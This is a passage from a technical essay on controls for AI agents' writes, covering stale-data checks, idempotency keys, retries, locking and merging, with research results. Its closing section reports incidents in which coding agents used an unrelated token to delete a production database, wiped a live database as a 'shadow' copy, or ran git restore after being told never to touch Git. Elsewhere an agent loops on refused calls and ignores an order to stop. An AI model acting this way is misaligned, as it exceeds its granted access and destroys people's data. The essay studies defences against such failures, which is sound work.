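If a batch can partly succeed, a single result for the whole batch is ambiguous. If the shop credits 197 of 200 late orders and reports "failed", the agent may resend all 200. Without idempotency keys or conditions on the writes, the shop then credits 197 customers twice. The shop can avoid this in two ways.

An **all-or-nothing rule** gives one result for the whole batch. It suits changes that belong together but works badly for large batches of unrelated ones. If each of 200 orders has a 1% chance of having changed since the agent read it, there is an 87% chance that at least one has changed and the whole batch is refused.

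With a **result per item**, each credit has its own key and status. The agent can then reconsider the three refused credits and leave the other 197 alone. If any outcomes are unknown, it resends those credits with their original keys.

### What may follow a refusal

An agent whose proposal was stale should read the current data, decide again, and submit a new proposal if the action is still right. In case A, it finds the colleague's note and proposes the credit again with revision 18. In case B, it finds the colleague's $80 and proposes nothing.

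The runtime must not skip the first two steps by putting revision 18 into the old proposal. In case B, that would grant the second credit. A proposal's revision should identify the data used to make the decision, and the old decision didn't use revision 18. With that number in the proposal, the check can detect only changes made after the refusal.

Kung and Robinson's transactions can restart automatically because the program recalculates its changes from the new data. An agent's changes come from the model, so an automatic restart has to include a new model call. The runtime can enforce this by accepting revision 18 only in a tool call that the model writes after receiving the current order. If the model still proposes another credit when the order already shows the colleague's, the revision matches, and only a condition such as `credit = 0` stops the write.

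If the agent can't fix the cause of a refusal, such as a denied permission, it should stop calling the tool and tell the user, according to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026).

### When a revised proposal gets a new key

Suppose the agent requests an $80 refund and then decides that $60 is right. If the applier refused the first request, the agent can safely request the $60 with a new idempotency key. If the first request timed out, a new key could give the customer both refunds, $140 in total, so the agent must first find out whether the $80 refund went through, by looking it up or asking a person.

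A new key is therefore safe only after the service has definitely refused every copy of the request. If an earlier copy may still be in transit, keeping the old key ensures that at most one version takes effect. Even after a definite refusal, a new key is often unnecessary. The shop's applier stores nothing under a refused proposal's key, so a corrected proposal can reuse it. A new key is necessary if the service stores refusals under their keys, or if the agent has chosen a different action.

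An idempotency key doesn't establish that the user still approves the action. *NOMOS* (2026) presents a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls. In one case, a customer confirmed a flight booking, but the first attempt failed because of a data-format error. The agent tried again without telling the customer. The check blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. *NOMOS* argues that a retry needs its own authorization because it can differ from what the user approved. This seems too strict for an exact repeat. The runtime could store a fingerprint of the approved booking and ask again only if the details had changed.

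### How the wording of a refusal affects agents

Zheng and colleagues also used ShiftGuard to measure how agents respond to different refusal messages. In every case, the change that caused the refusal had made the write unsafe, so the agent should not retry it. Four small open models responded to a total of 1,839 refusals under each message. The table shows how often they retried the write.

| Model | Told that the version changed, with a possibly outdated copy | Told that the version changed, with the authoritative state | Told that a precondition failed, with the authoritative state | Told which condition failed, with its current value |
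|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 43.3% | 9.8% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.5% | 86.7% | 13.3% | 4.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 21.8% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 26.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 48.2% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 1.6% |

The outdated copy did the most harm when it didn't yet show a write that had already taken effect. In those cases, agents retried the write 82% of the time.

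The models differed a lot in what helped them. Excluding Llama, the rate fell from about 31% to 5% once agents had the authoritative state. Llama mostly ignored the new data and stopped only when the message stated that a precondition had failed. Naming the condition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points the researchers had set as the smallest meaningful difference. Naming it is still worthwhile because the applier has already identified which condition failed.

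None of these attempts could do damage, because the check would have refused them too. The experiment also can't show whether clear messages discourage correct retries, since a model that always gave up would have scored perfectly.

In the LeanGuard experiments, Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models on simulated customer-service tasks, where an agent can often fix the cause of a refusal, for instance by asking the customer to confirm. When the refusal included the broken rule and a hint, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The share of refused actions that agents later completed by meeting the missing requirement rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Most refused actions still went no further, in many cases rightly.

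If the agent should retry, the error message should say exactly what to do. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested this in 24 scenarios where a service had received too many requests. Five recent GPT models recovered in 6% of trials when the message said "Wait before retrying.", and in 88% when it told them to wait a few seconds and named the tool to call again. GPT-6 Astra improved from 11% to 89%, so stronger models need clear messages too. For a temporary fault, it is simpler for the applier to wait and retry on its own.

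### Reject and rerun

Salas (2026), in *Authority at Commit Time*, combines many of these rules in a protocol for companies that run many agents. The agents can only make proposals, and one authoritative service decides which take effect. Each proposal lists the policies and facts it depends on, as well as the versions of the model, prompts and tools that produced it. If any of these has changed in a way that affects the task, the service rejects the proposal as stale and returns the current state with a reason. The agent's runtime then does the following:

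1. It discards the stale attempt and any unfinished work based on it.
2. It loads the current policies, facts, tools and model that the task requires.
3. It restarts the task from a checkpoint that the service accepts as valid.
4. It submits the result with a new attempt number. If the intended effect is the same, its identifier stays the same.

The last rule separates attempts from effects, as the shop's applier does with proposal numbers and keys. An unrelated change doesn't make a proposal stale. If a proposal is current but fails the service's other checks, the service returns it for correction, blocks it or refers it to a person. If the runtime can't reach the service, it must wait and may not make the decision itself.

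Salas tested a prototype on an invented process for approving suppliers. A tax rule changed partway through, and in all three runs the system repeated the tax check and kept the completed legal check. When a proposal still lacked a required fact after a correction, the system carried out nothing and escalated the problem.

In a second test, on a single computer, the service rejected eight tasks that relied on a withdrawn component, and each then took effect once through a replacement. Eight unaffected tasks went ahead as planned. Salas wrote the test processes himself and used recorded model outputs in the second test, so the results show that the parts work together but not how often real agents would have to start over.

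### The case against failing closed

**Lost availability.** A write that depends on several checks can go ahead only when all of them are working. If a credit needs five services, each available 99.9% of the time and failing independently, credits are unavailable for about 3.6 hours a month. Faults in the checking software also block writes. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls on the customer-service tasks, 72 of them because of faults in the program that connects the rules to the shop's or airline's data. Reddy and colleagues let writes through when a gate crashes to avoid such refusals.

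Salas replies that an outage is visible and that companies know how to handle one by running spare copies of the service and queueing work. If agents continued with outdated permissions, the damage could go unnoticed. Letting writes through also gives an attacker a reason to crash the check. The reply is strongest for writes that are hard to undo. A shop could reasonably allow a limited number of $80 credits during an outage and review them afterwards.

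Strict permissions can reduce task completion far more than outages do. In a separate test on attacks, Sankar and colleagues used a guard that let agents read but not write. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, compared with 53.1% without the guard. In telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed a write, agents still completed about 75%. The drop in completed tasks came mainly from permissions that were too narrow for the work, and it would have occurred even if every check had run perfectly.

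**Endless retries.** An agent that gets a refusal may repeat the call or try one forbidden call after another. *MENTOR* (2026), a paper on guards for tool-using agents, prints a log in which a guarded agent cycled through the same three calls from step 5 to step 44 and did not stop when the runtime then told it to finish. Sometimes the rule itself makes progress impossible. One draft rule in *NOMOS* blocked all tools, including those for identifying customers, until the agent had identified the customer. The system found this deadlock in 4 of 53 draft rules for a shop and removed the affected tools from the rules.

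A retry limit stops such loops, provided the runtime enforces it. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a check that, after a second refusal, tells the agent to answer the user and not call the tool again. Judging by the log in *MENTOR*, some agents would ignore that instruction. The design in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) is safer because, after a set number of failed corrections, it blocks the call permanently and alerts a person, who receives the full history and every refusal.

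The retry limit should count attempts at the same planned step, because an agent can get around a limit on identical calls by changing a word. It should also cover all layers of software combined. If a client library, the runtime and the model each make up to four attempts, one action can produce 64 requests. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* therefore requires a single limit on time and attempts for each failure, and forbids any layer from retrying what another has already retried.

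Refusing a write can also cause harm. If an agent detects that somebody has taken over a customer's account, waiting for a broken permission service may cost the customer money. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses this problem for robots controlled by language models. Its guard rejects ordinary actions when the data is stale or the checking program fails, but a separate policy authorizes a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force or calling for help. A shop could similarly let an agent temporarily freeze an account during an outage, but not delete it. Emergency actions should be easy to reverse, since the agent may be wrong about the emergency.

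A proposal escalated to a person needs an expiry time and a stated result in case nobody answers by then. That result can be no refund for a refund request, or a temporary freeze for a suspected account takeover.

**Pressure to add overrides.** If checks often refuse good proposals, staff will want a way around them, such as a "force" option or giving the agent its own login to the payment company. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that protection must be easy to use so that people routinely apply it correctly.

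Salas tested what happens when agents have such a login. The service authorized 18 actions, but 26 took effect because agents carried out eight directly. The service did not record those eight. A separate program found all of them by comparing the service's records with the outside system's log, but only after they had taken effect.

An override is safer if it is also a proposal. A manager could approve one exact change at the current revision, under their own login, and waive only the condition that failed. The applier would still look up the idempotency key and record the decision.

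Narrower conditions refuse fewer safe writes than a revision check does, so staff need to override them less often. The shop should also review its refusals regularly, and correct or remove any condition that is usually wrong before staff get used to overriding it.

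## The cost of conflicts for slow agents and ways to reduce it

The main objection to revision checks is that a refused write can waste minutes of paid work. Kung and Robinson's transactions lost only milliseconds when they restarted, but an agent may lose ten minutes spent investigating a complaint. In *ATCC*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss with an agent that books flights through a database. A booking took about 20 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 milliseconds for an ordinary transaction. After a conflict, the agent often had to repeat 8 to 15 database statements. In the worst cases, it wasted about 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that model providers charge for.

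### How many attempts a write takes

Suppose others change an item at random moments, at an average rate *r*, and the agent needs time *T* between reading the item and writing to it. As before, the chance of a conflict is 1 − e^(−*rT*). If a refused agent starts over, each attempt succeeds with probability e^(−*rT*). The average number of attempts is 1 divided by that probability, or e^(*rT*).

For an agent that needs 10 minutes, this gives:

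| Changes per hour | Chance of a conflict | Average attempts | Average total time | Total time if the runtime stops the agent at each change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.2 | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 6 | 63% | 2.7 | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 24 | 98% | 55 | 9.1 hours | 2.2 hours |

The last column is for a runtime that restarts the agent as soon as the item changes, so the agent doesn't finish work that the check will reject. The average total time is then (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r*. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar improvement in which the runtime can interrupt model runs.

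The formula assumes that changes arrive independently at a constant rate, that every change causes a refusal, and that each attempt takes the same time. Real changes often come in bursts. A complaint may lead to five edits to an order within a few minutes and none for the rest of the day, so an agent that waits for the burst to end will do much better than the formula predicts.

The 9-hour estimate depends most on the assumption that the agent starts from scratch after each refusal. An agent usually still has its notes on the complaint and only needs to reread the order and decide again. If that takes 45 seconds, then at 24 changes an hour the agent needs an average of 1.35 retries after a failed first attempt, and the task takes about 11 minutes instead of 9 hours. The time lost to conflicts therefore depends mainly on how much of its work an agent can keep.

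Agents can also cause each other's conflicts. If five agents start at the same time and each needs 10 minutes to change the same order, one succeeds and four start again, then one of those four succeeds, and so on. The last finishes after 50 minutes, the same as if they had taken turns, but together they make 15 attempts instead of 5. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which agents tried to cancel the same order or change its address. As in the first round of the example above, most attempts failed, with an optimistic check refusing three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight.

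### Locks and leases

A lock avoids repeated work by making others wait. If an agent locks an order for 10 minutes and others want to change it 24 times an hour, the lock delays four changes by an average of five minutes each. The agent also has to hold the lock from read to write. In a simulated test by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents that locked the order only during each tool call broke the order's rules 4.9 times per run, about as often as agents without locks (5.0). Holding one lock for the whole task prevented this, but agents then had to wait even when they were working on different orders.

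Agents that lock several items can deadlock, or block each other permanently. Lyu and colleagues replayed their Kubernetes accident with two-phase locking, in which an agent takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and holds every lock until it finishes. Both agents began by reading widely, and after 16 seconds each needed to write something the other had locked for reading. The system cancelled the release agent's work and made it start over, so the two tasks took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when run one after the other.

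A lease is a lock that expires, so a crashed agent can't block an order forever. The runtime can renew it during long tasks, up to a maximum. But a lease may expire while a write is on its way:

- **0 minutes:** the agent takes a 15-minute lease on order 4412 at revision 17.
- **14 minutes:** it sends the $80 credit, and the network delays the request.
- **15 minutes:** the lease expires, and a colleague grants $80.
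- **16 minutes:** the agent's request arrives.

A revision check rejects the late request, and a fencing number that rises with each new lease would do the same. With that protection in place, the lease only has to reduce the number of conflicts. The shop could let staff override the lease, because the agent would lose some work but the override wouldn't cause a double credit.

Zhou and colleagues designed ATCC, a database method that uses locks only where a conflict would waste a lot of work. Every transaction starts without locks. A policy trained by trial and error then estimates that risk from signals such as how long the agent pauses between statements and how often other transactions use the same rows. If the risk is high, the database confirms that the rows haven't changed since the agent read them, and locks them. Other transactions can still read the last saved values. When two transactions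 want the same lock, the one that has done more work usually gets priority, and the database may cancel the other.

In the flight-booking test, ATCC completed about 2.5 times as many bookings as a purely optimistic method and used an estimated 13,000 tokens per booking instead of 33,000. In a simulated test with few conflicts, the two methods performed about equally. The simulated agents paused for 1 to 20 milliseconds between operations, far less time than a real model takes, so the paper's larger gains from those simulations are weak evidence about real agents. ATCC works only for data in one database.

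### Smaller items and shorter gaps

Because *r* and *T* are both in the exponent, modest reductions in either can save a lot of work. If an order that changes 24 times an hour is split into four parts with separate revisions, and the changes fall evenly on them, each part changes 6 times an hour and the average number of attempts falls from 55 to 2.7. A condition check reduces refusals further. The drawback of splitting is that a rule may involve two parts, so the write has to check both.

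Halving *T* to 5 minutes would reduce the 55 attempts to 7.4. The agent can shorten the gap by doing its slow research first, then rereading the order and deciding. In Zhou and colleagues' flight-booking test, about half of the statements explored data that rarely changes. The final booking phase used 3% of the rows but made over 90% of the writes. An agent that works this way needs protection mainly during the short final phase.

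In the timed ShiftGuard test, Zheng and colleagues found that unsafe unchecked writes rose from 1.2% to 5.0% when the agent's pause grew from 0.05 to 0.3 seconds. In this setup, one other program was making changes, most of them harmful.

A short final phase helps only if the model reconsiders its decision. After spending ten minutes gathering reasons to issue a credit, the model may issue it whatever the last read shows. The earlier research can also go out of date, for instance if the shop changes its compensation policy.

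### Merging separate fields

A program can try to merge a write based on an old revision with the newer version instead of refusing it. In a three-way merge, the program compares both versions with the one they started from. If only one side changed a field, the program keeps that change. If both sides changed the same field in different ways, it reports a conflict.

This would rescue an agent that saves a whole order after a colleague has added a note, since the merged order keeps the note. But a merge can succeed for every field and still break a rule. Suppose the courier doesn't deliver to PO boxes. An agent upgrades a parcel from post to courier while the customer changes the address:

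| Field | Original | Agent's version | Customer's version | Merged order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery method | Post | Courier | Post | Courier |
| Address | 8 Mill Lane | 8 Mill Lane | PO Box 210 | PO Box 210 |

Each version is valid on its own, and no field has competing changes, but the courier can't deliver the merged order. The applier should therefore check the merged record against the shop's rules before saving it, and do both in the same transaction.

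A merge can also keep a change after the reason for it has gone. For example, an agent grants an $80 credit for a parcel recorded as late while a colleague corrects the record to show it arrived on time. The credit and the delivery status are separate fields, so the two changes merge without a conflict, and the customer gets a credit for a delay that never happened. A check on the merged record catches this only if someone has written a rule connecting the two fields.

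### Data types that always merge

Conflict-free replicated data types (CRDTs) need no conflict handling, because any two copies can merge automatically. Each writer can update its own copy without waiting, and once every copy has received all the updates, the copies are identical.

A simple example is a counter that only goes up. It stores a separate total for each writer, and its value is the sum of those totals. To merge two copies, a program keeps the larger total for each writer. Merging the same copies again changes nothing, so a repeated message is harmless.

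For order 4412, this counter would make the error in case B permanent. The colleague's and the agent's totals are each $80, so every copy would show that the customer has $160. CRDTs preserve every update, but the shop needs to reject one. They suit data such as notes and tags, where everyone's additions should be kept. Lyu and colleagues point out that CRDTs handle only operations whose order doesn't matter, which excludes most business logic, and can't enforce rules across several items.

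*StateFuse* (Volkov, Li and Luo, 2026) uses the same kind of merge for agents' memory but keeps contradictions visible. If one agent records a deadline of 25 March and another records 26 March, the merged memory contains both dates and marks them as a conflict. A program or model can then choose one for the task at hand or decline to choose, but it can't delete either from the history. A correction can withdraw one entry or every entry with the same meaning, including copies that arrive later.

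On 282 questions with conflicting information, StateFuse answered 97.5% correctly, the same as a memory that kept only the latest entry. When StateFuse declined to answer close conflicts, its accuracy fell to 64.9%. It still answered 2.1% of the questions incorrectly, so declining prevented hardly any errors on this test, where the latest entry was usually right.

In a simulated task where agents could verify facts before acting, agents whose memory kept conflicting values visible always succeeded, while those whose memory kept only one value succeeded 60% of the time and acted on a wrong value the other 40%. A plain list of all recorded values worked as well as StateFuse. Neither memory checks the outside world when a write happens, so a payment based on either still needs its own check.

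### Separate branches

Coding agents often work in separate branches, each with its own copy of the files, and merge their work at the end. They don't have to wait for each other, and one agent's half-finished changes can't affect the others. Git, the most widely used version control system, normally refuses to update a shared branch if the branch contains commits the sender doesn't have. This works like a revision check on the whole branch.

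The merge can go wrong in the same way as the merge of the parcel order. If one agent renames a function while another adds a call to it under the old name in a different file, Git reports no conflict, but the program fails. Tests on the merged code catch many such errors, but only in the behaviour they cover. A model or a person can also review the merge, but Lyu and colleagues warn that reviewers often can't tell from the code why each agent made its changes.

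Branches don't help with systems that can't be copied. A team can't give each agent its own copy of a live Kubernetes cluster and merge the copies later, nor can it merge two emails that have already been sent.

### CoAgent: telling the agent what changed

An ordinary transaction can't judge whether a change matters to it, so the database has to block it or make it start over. A language model can often judge this and repair only the affected part of its work. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent on this idea in June 2026. Its protocol, MTPO, works as follows:

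1. **Fixed order.** Before the agents start, the runtime gives each one a place in an order. They then work at the same time, but the result should be the same as if they had worked one after another in that order.
2. **Filtered reads.** An agent sees changes by agents placed before it, but not by agents placed after it. If the live data already contains a later agent's change, the runtime provides an older copy or a recorded result, or temporarily undoes the change.
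3. **Immediate writes.** Writes take effect at once. If an earlier agent's write arrives too late, the runtime undoes the later agents' writes to that item and puts everything back in the right order. It can skip this if a later write would overwrite the late one anyway.
4. **Notices.** When an agent changes something that a later agent has already read, the runtime adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. The model decides whether the change matters and corrects whatever depended on the old value.

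Without a fixed order, agents could keep correcting each other forever. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, and one agent must set *x* to half of *y* while the other must set *y* to half of *x*. Each correction would change the number the other agent relied on. In MTPO, notices go only from earlier agents to later ones. The first agent sets *x* to 4. The second, which had read *x* as 8 and set *y* to 4, gets a notice, changes *y* to 2 and stops.

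Undoing a write requires preparation, because a deleted database can't be restored from the command that deleted it. Each tool therefore has three parts. The first saves whatever an undo would need, such as a copy of the database, the second makes the change, and the third reverses it. Each tool also declares which items it reads and writes, so that the runtime can determine which agents to notify.

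In the replayed Kubernetes accident, the release agent read the geo service's faulty image before the repair agent fixed the service at 15.7 seconds. The runtime notified the release agent, which reread the image and corrected its trial copy with a single command, finishing 6.4 seconds after the repair. When an optimistic check discarded the release agent's work instead, redoing it took about 29 seconds.

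Lyu and colleagues also tested ten pairs of tasks, half from a simulated office and half from a live cluster. They wrote the second task in each pair to conflict with the first, and ran each pair ten times with each method, using DeepSeek v4 flash, a cheap model.

| Method | Replayed accident | Average speed, ten pairs | Average tokens, ten pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 s, correct | 1× | 1× |
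| No coordination | 31.8 s, wrong | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s, correct | 1.04× | Substantially more |
| Optimistic check with full restart | 63.7 s, correct | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| MTPO | 32.8 s, correct | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Without coordination, only 13% of the runs ended correctly. MTPO was nearly as fast and far more reliable. Its success rate was about 5 percentage points below that of running the agents one after the other.

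The comparison puts optimistic checks at a greater disadvantage than ordinary use would, because every pair was designed to conflict and a refused agent had to redo everything. An agent that kept its earlier work and reread only the changed items would lose much less, but the experiment didn't include one. It also ran only two agents at a time, so it doesn't show how well models handle a stream of notices from many others.

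Most agents that manage servers use a command line, which doesn't declare what a command will read or change. CoAgent therefore has a second agent, the ToolSmith, that turns commands into tools that declare their reads and writes and include undo steps. The ToolSmith built 25 tools over 71 server-repair tasks. Agents with these tools solved 63 of the tasks, while agents with a plain command line solved 45. Lyu and colleagues attribute the gain to knowledge about earlier faults that had accumulated in the tools, so the result isn't evidence about handling conflicts.

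### When the model misjudges a conflict

In 5 of the 100 MTPO runs, the agent received a notice but misjudged whether the change mattered to its task. The protocol does not block or correct the result when this happens. The proof that MTPO gives the same result as agents taking turns assumes that models always judge notices correctly. If a model misjudged one conflict in 20, independently each time, a task with ten conflicts would have about a 40% chance of at least one mistake.

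Lyu and colleagues expect stronger models to make fewer such errors, which seems likely. But a model's repair is also a new write, which can be wrong in new ways. *Mnemosyne* (Chang, Geng and Chang, 2026) warns that a model-generated action can have the right form and still be stale or conflict with other work. A condition check would catch some of these mistakes. In the Kubernetes example, a program could refuse to send traffic to the trial copy unless its image matches the live service's.

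Notices also depend on every change going through CoAgent's tools. If the colleague in case B issues the $80 credit through the shop's ordinary website, the runtime doesn't detect it and can't notify the agent. A revision check in the database would still reject the agent's write.

Some effects, such as payments and emails to customers, can't be undone, so CoAgent holds them back until every earlier agent has finished. This is safe with respect to those agents, but if the first agent works for an hour, the second agent's email has to wait an hour.

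Other effects only look reversible. Suppose CoAgent grants the $80 credit immediately and the customer spends it 30 seconds later. If the runtime then has to undo the credit, there is nothing left to take back. A tool's developer should treat an effect as irreversible if someone outside the system can act on it before the agents finish.

### Sagas and compensation

CoAgent's undo operations come from sagas, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described in 1987 as a way to run long transactions without holding locks throughout. A saga splits a long task into short steps that take effect one by one. Each step has a compensating action that reverses it as far as possible. If step 4 fails, the program compensates for steps 3, 2 and 1, in that order.

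For example, an agent might cancel a replacement parcel, grant an $80 credit and then try to book a collection for the damaged item. If no collection is available, the saga removes the credit and orders the replacement again. This recovers from failures but doesn't prevent conflicts, since others can see and change the order between steps.

A compensating action is itself a write and can be stale or duplicate. If the credit was 0 before the saga, setting it back to 0 would also erase any credit a colleague has granted since. The action should instead subtract the saga's own $80, with an idempotency key so that a retry doesn't subtract it twice. A compensating action can also fail, for example if the replacement is now out of stock, and then a person has to sort out the result.

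Mohammadi and colleagues measured how often compensation fails for emails. They ran 500 tasks that ended in cancellation, for reasons such as a failed tool or outdated data, so none of the 500 emails should have been sent. With saga-style compensation, the agent still sent 400 of them. It sent 200 when it was restored from a checkpoint and rerun.

### Holding effects back until the end

Atomix, the system that Mohammadi and colleagues built, let out none of these emails and still sent all 500 emails in a matching set of tasks where they were right. It separates running a tool from making the effect final, and treats three kinds of effect differently:

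- **Reversible** effects, such as a hotel booking with free cancellation, happen immediately. If the task fails, Atomix compensates for them.
- **Bufferable** effects, such as changes to local files, stay in a private area until the end.
- **Irreversible** effects, such as emails, wait at a gate. The agent learns only that the email is in a queue.

When the agent finishes a group of related actions, Atomix seals the group so that no more actions can join it. Each group has a position *e* in an overall order, and each resource *r* has a frontier, a number that marks how far earlier work on it has finished. The group may take effect once frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource it read or changed. If an earlier group has changed something the later group read, Atomix cancels the later group and tries it again.

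In the test with conflicting changes to an order, Atomix prevented all violations without measurable waiting. An agent may still have to plan again after a cancellation, which takes extra model work. When Mohammadi and colleagues combined conflicts, faults and emails in one simulated test, Atomix completed 84% of runs cleanly at the lower fault rate, and a plain optimistic check with retries completed 82%. The difference is not significant, so the simpler method may be good enough for many tasks.

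Atomix also depends on developers describing each tool correctly. In tests where a tool's description deliberately left out some of the resources it used, 66 of 200 runs broke a rule. Labelling irreversible effects as reversible released 17 of 200 too early. The prototype runs in a single process. If a group contains two emails and the second fails, it can't recall the first.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back even more. It runs an agent's file changes on a shadow copy and puts messages and other outside actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks all of them together against the user's intent, the agent's permissions and the company's policy, then either releases or discards them. Discarding the file changes takes about 4 milliseconds. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may already have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

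Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in its main test, compared with 14 for existing defences. But the risks were security problems, such as leaking a password or deleting many files. No second writer changed the data during a task, so the test provides no evidence about stale writes. A shadow copy is also impractical for work such as debugging a live cluster, where the agent has to see the real effect of one change before choosing the next.

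### Which designs check the final write

*When AI Agents Commit* (2026) requires a successful check to stay protected until the system has acted on it. The designs meet this requirement to different degrees.

| Design | Enforced check at the final write |
|---|---|
| Lease | Only with a revision check or fencing number |
| Merging by field | Only if the applier tests the merged record |
| CRDTs and StateFuse | None, since every update goes in |
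| Git branches | The shared branch must not have moved, but its content can still be wrong |
| Saga | None, apart from checks that the developer adds to each step |
| CoAgent | The runtime enforces the order of writes, but the model decides whether a change matters |
| Atomix | Yes, though reversible effects have already happened by then |
| ATCC | Yes, through locks or a comparison of row versions |
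| Cordon | Yes for policy and permissions, but untested with competing writers |

A shop can combine CoAgent's notices with an enforced check. An agent learns early from a notice that order 4412 has changed and can adjust before wasting much work. If the notice never arrives or the model misjudges it, the applier still refuses the write. The shop hardly needs notices for short tasks like the $80 credit, because the agent can reread the order after a refusal and deciding again takes under a minute. Notices are most useful when several agents work for a long time on the same files or servers.

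## Which destructive errors these controls stop

Revision checks keep agents from acting on old data, and idempotency keys keep them from acting twice. These controls don't address the error in the best-known cases of agents destroying data, where the agent sent a valid command once, to the wrong target.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies and keeps its database with Railway, a hosting company. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database as follows:

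1. The agent was working in staging, a copy of the system for trying out changes, and found that some login details didn't match.
2. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the disk on which Railway stores a database.
3. It looked for a token, a code that gives programs access to an account, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage domain names.
4. It sent Railway a single delete command. The volume held the production database, the one customers were using, and the volume's backups disappeared with it. This took nine seconds.

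Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. Crane wrote his account more than 30 hours later, when he had only a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't yet tell him whether it could recover the rest. He included the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The agent produced this explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the call, but the guess would fit a task in staging.

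In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, Abdelwahab confirms the command and the token and reports that Railway has recovered the data. He says the backups looked unavailable only because the command had also deleted Railway's records of them. He adds that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off-site, but doesn't say which copy the recovery used. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

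Crane writes that every Railway token has full powers, but Abdelwahab says customers could already create tokens for a single project or environment, though Railway's token page didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could do far more than manage domain names.

They also agree that Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions made through its API took effect without delay. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covers both.

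Another customer had already lost data because of this gap. On 13 April, antjanlaban deleted the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a database service that had two attached (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026). A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent, so the missing delay seems to have been just as dangerous for people.

### Later cases

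On 28 July 2026 a coding agent mistook a production database for a disposable one. According to the developer's Reddit report, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), he had given Claude Opus 5 access to the live database of a personal project and let it repair the database's structure with a tool called Prisma. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two database structures, and gave the production address as the "shadow database". *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's own blog, confirms that Prisma empties the shadow database at the start of every run without a confirmation prompt.

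Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that all 22 database tables were lost. Prisma then began to rebuild them from an outdated folder, but two tables missing from that folder were never restored. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Only he has described what the agent did, but the mechanism is real, and azarapersi reports losing a production database to the same mistake in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*.

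TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that in September Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The story comes from a single Reddit post that is no longer online, so it remains unverified.

Even the agent's involvement is disputed in the case of the Swedish television show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, lost the finished edit of a whole season. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that anonymous sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it. The broadcaster, TV4, first said it knew nothing about AI being involved. Its programme director then denied that an agent had acted on its own, and TV4 finally attributed the loss to human error at Mastiff, according to The Insider's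 *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. Mastiff declined to comment. TV4 confirms that the backup failed and the raw footage survived. It has moved the premiere from 22 November 2026 to 2027, according to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*.

tianpan.co's *Two Writers, One Working Tree* gives a second-hand account of the case closest to a lost update. A user had told OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, never to touch Git, but it ran `git restore` on several files. The command reset them to the last version saved in Git, and the user's later edits were lost.

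### The incidents compared with the controls

| Incident | Was the data stale? | Was the call a duplicate? | Would a required condition have failed? | Would review or a delay have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | No sign of it | No | Yes: "the volume is in staging" | Yes, either one |
| Wrong volume, 13 April | No sign of it | No | Not "is in staging", since the service was in production | Yes, a delay |
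| Prisma shadow database | Only the folder used for rebuilding | No | Yes: "the database is disposable" | Review, if it showed which database Prisma would empty |
| 48,218 files (unverified) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a delay, such as a trash folder |
| Television edit (agent's role disputed) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Probably a delay |
| Codex and `git restore` | Possibly, if the agent had read the files before the user's edits | No | Yes: "the files have no unsaved edits" | Yes, either one |

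An idempotency key would not have prevented any of the losses whose cause is known. A revision check might have prevented one, the Codex case, but only if it had applied to shell commands as well as to the agent's editing tool.

### Why a wrong deletion passes both checks

An applier like the shop's that checked the key and revision, but not the environment, would have carried out the PocketOS deletion if nobody had changed the volume's record since the agent read it. The key would have been new, so the request wouldn't have been a repeat. The command was well formed, the account had the right to delete volumes, and the revision would have matched.

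Neither check tests whether the agent has named the volume it should delete, so both can pass when it names the wrong one or shouldn't delete anything at all.

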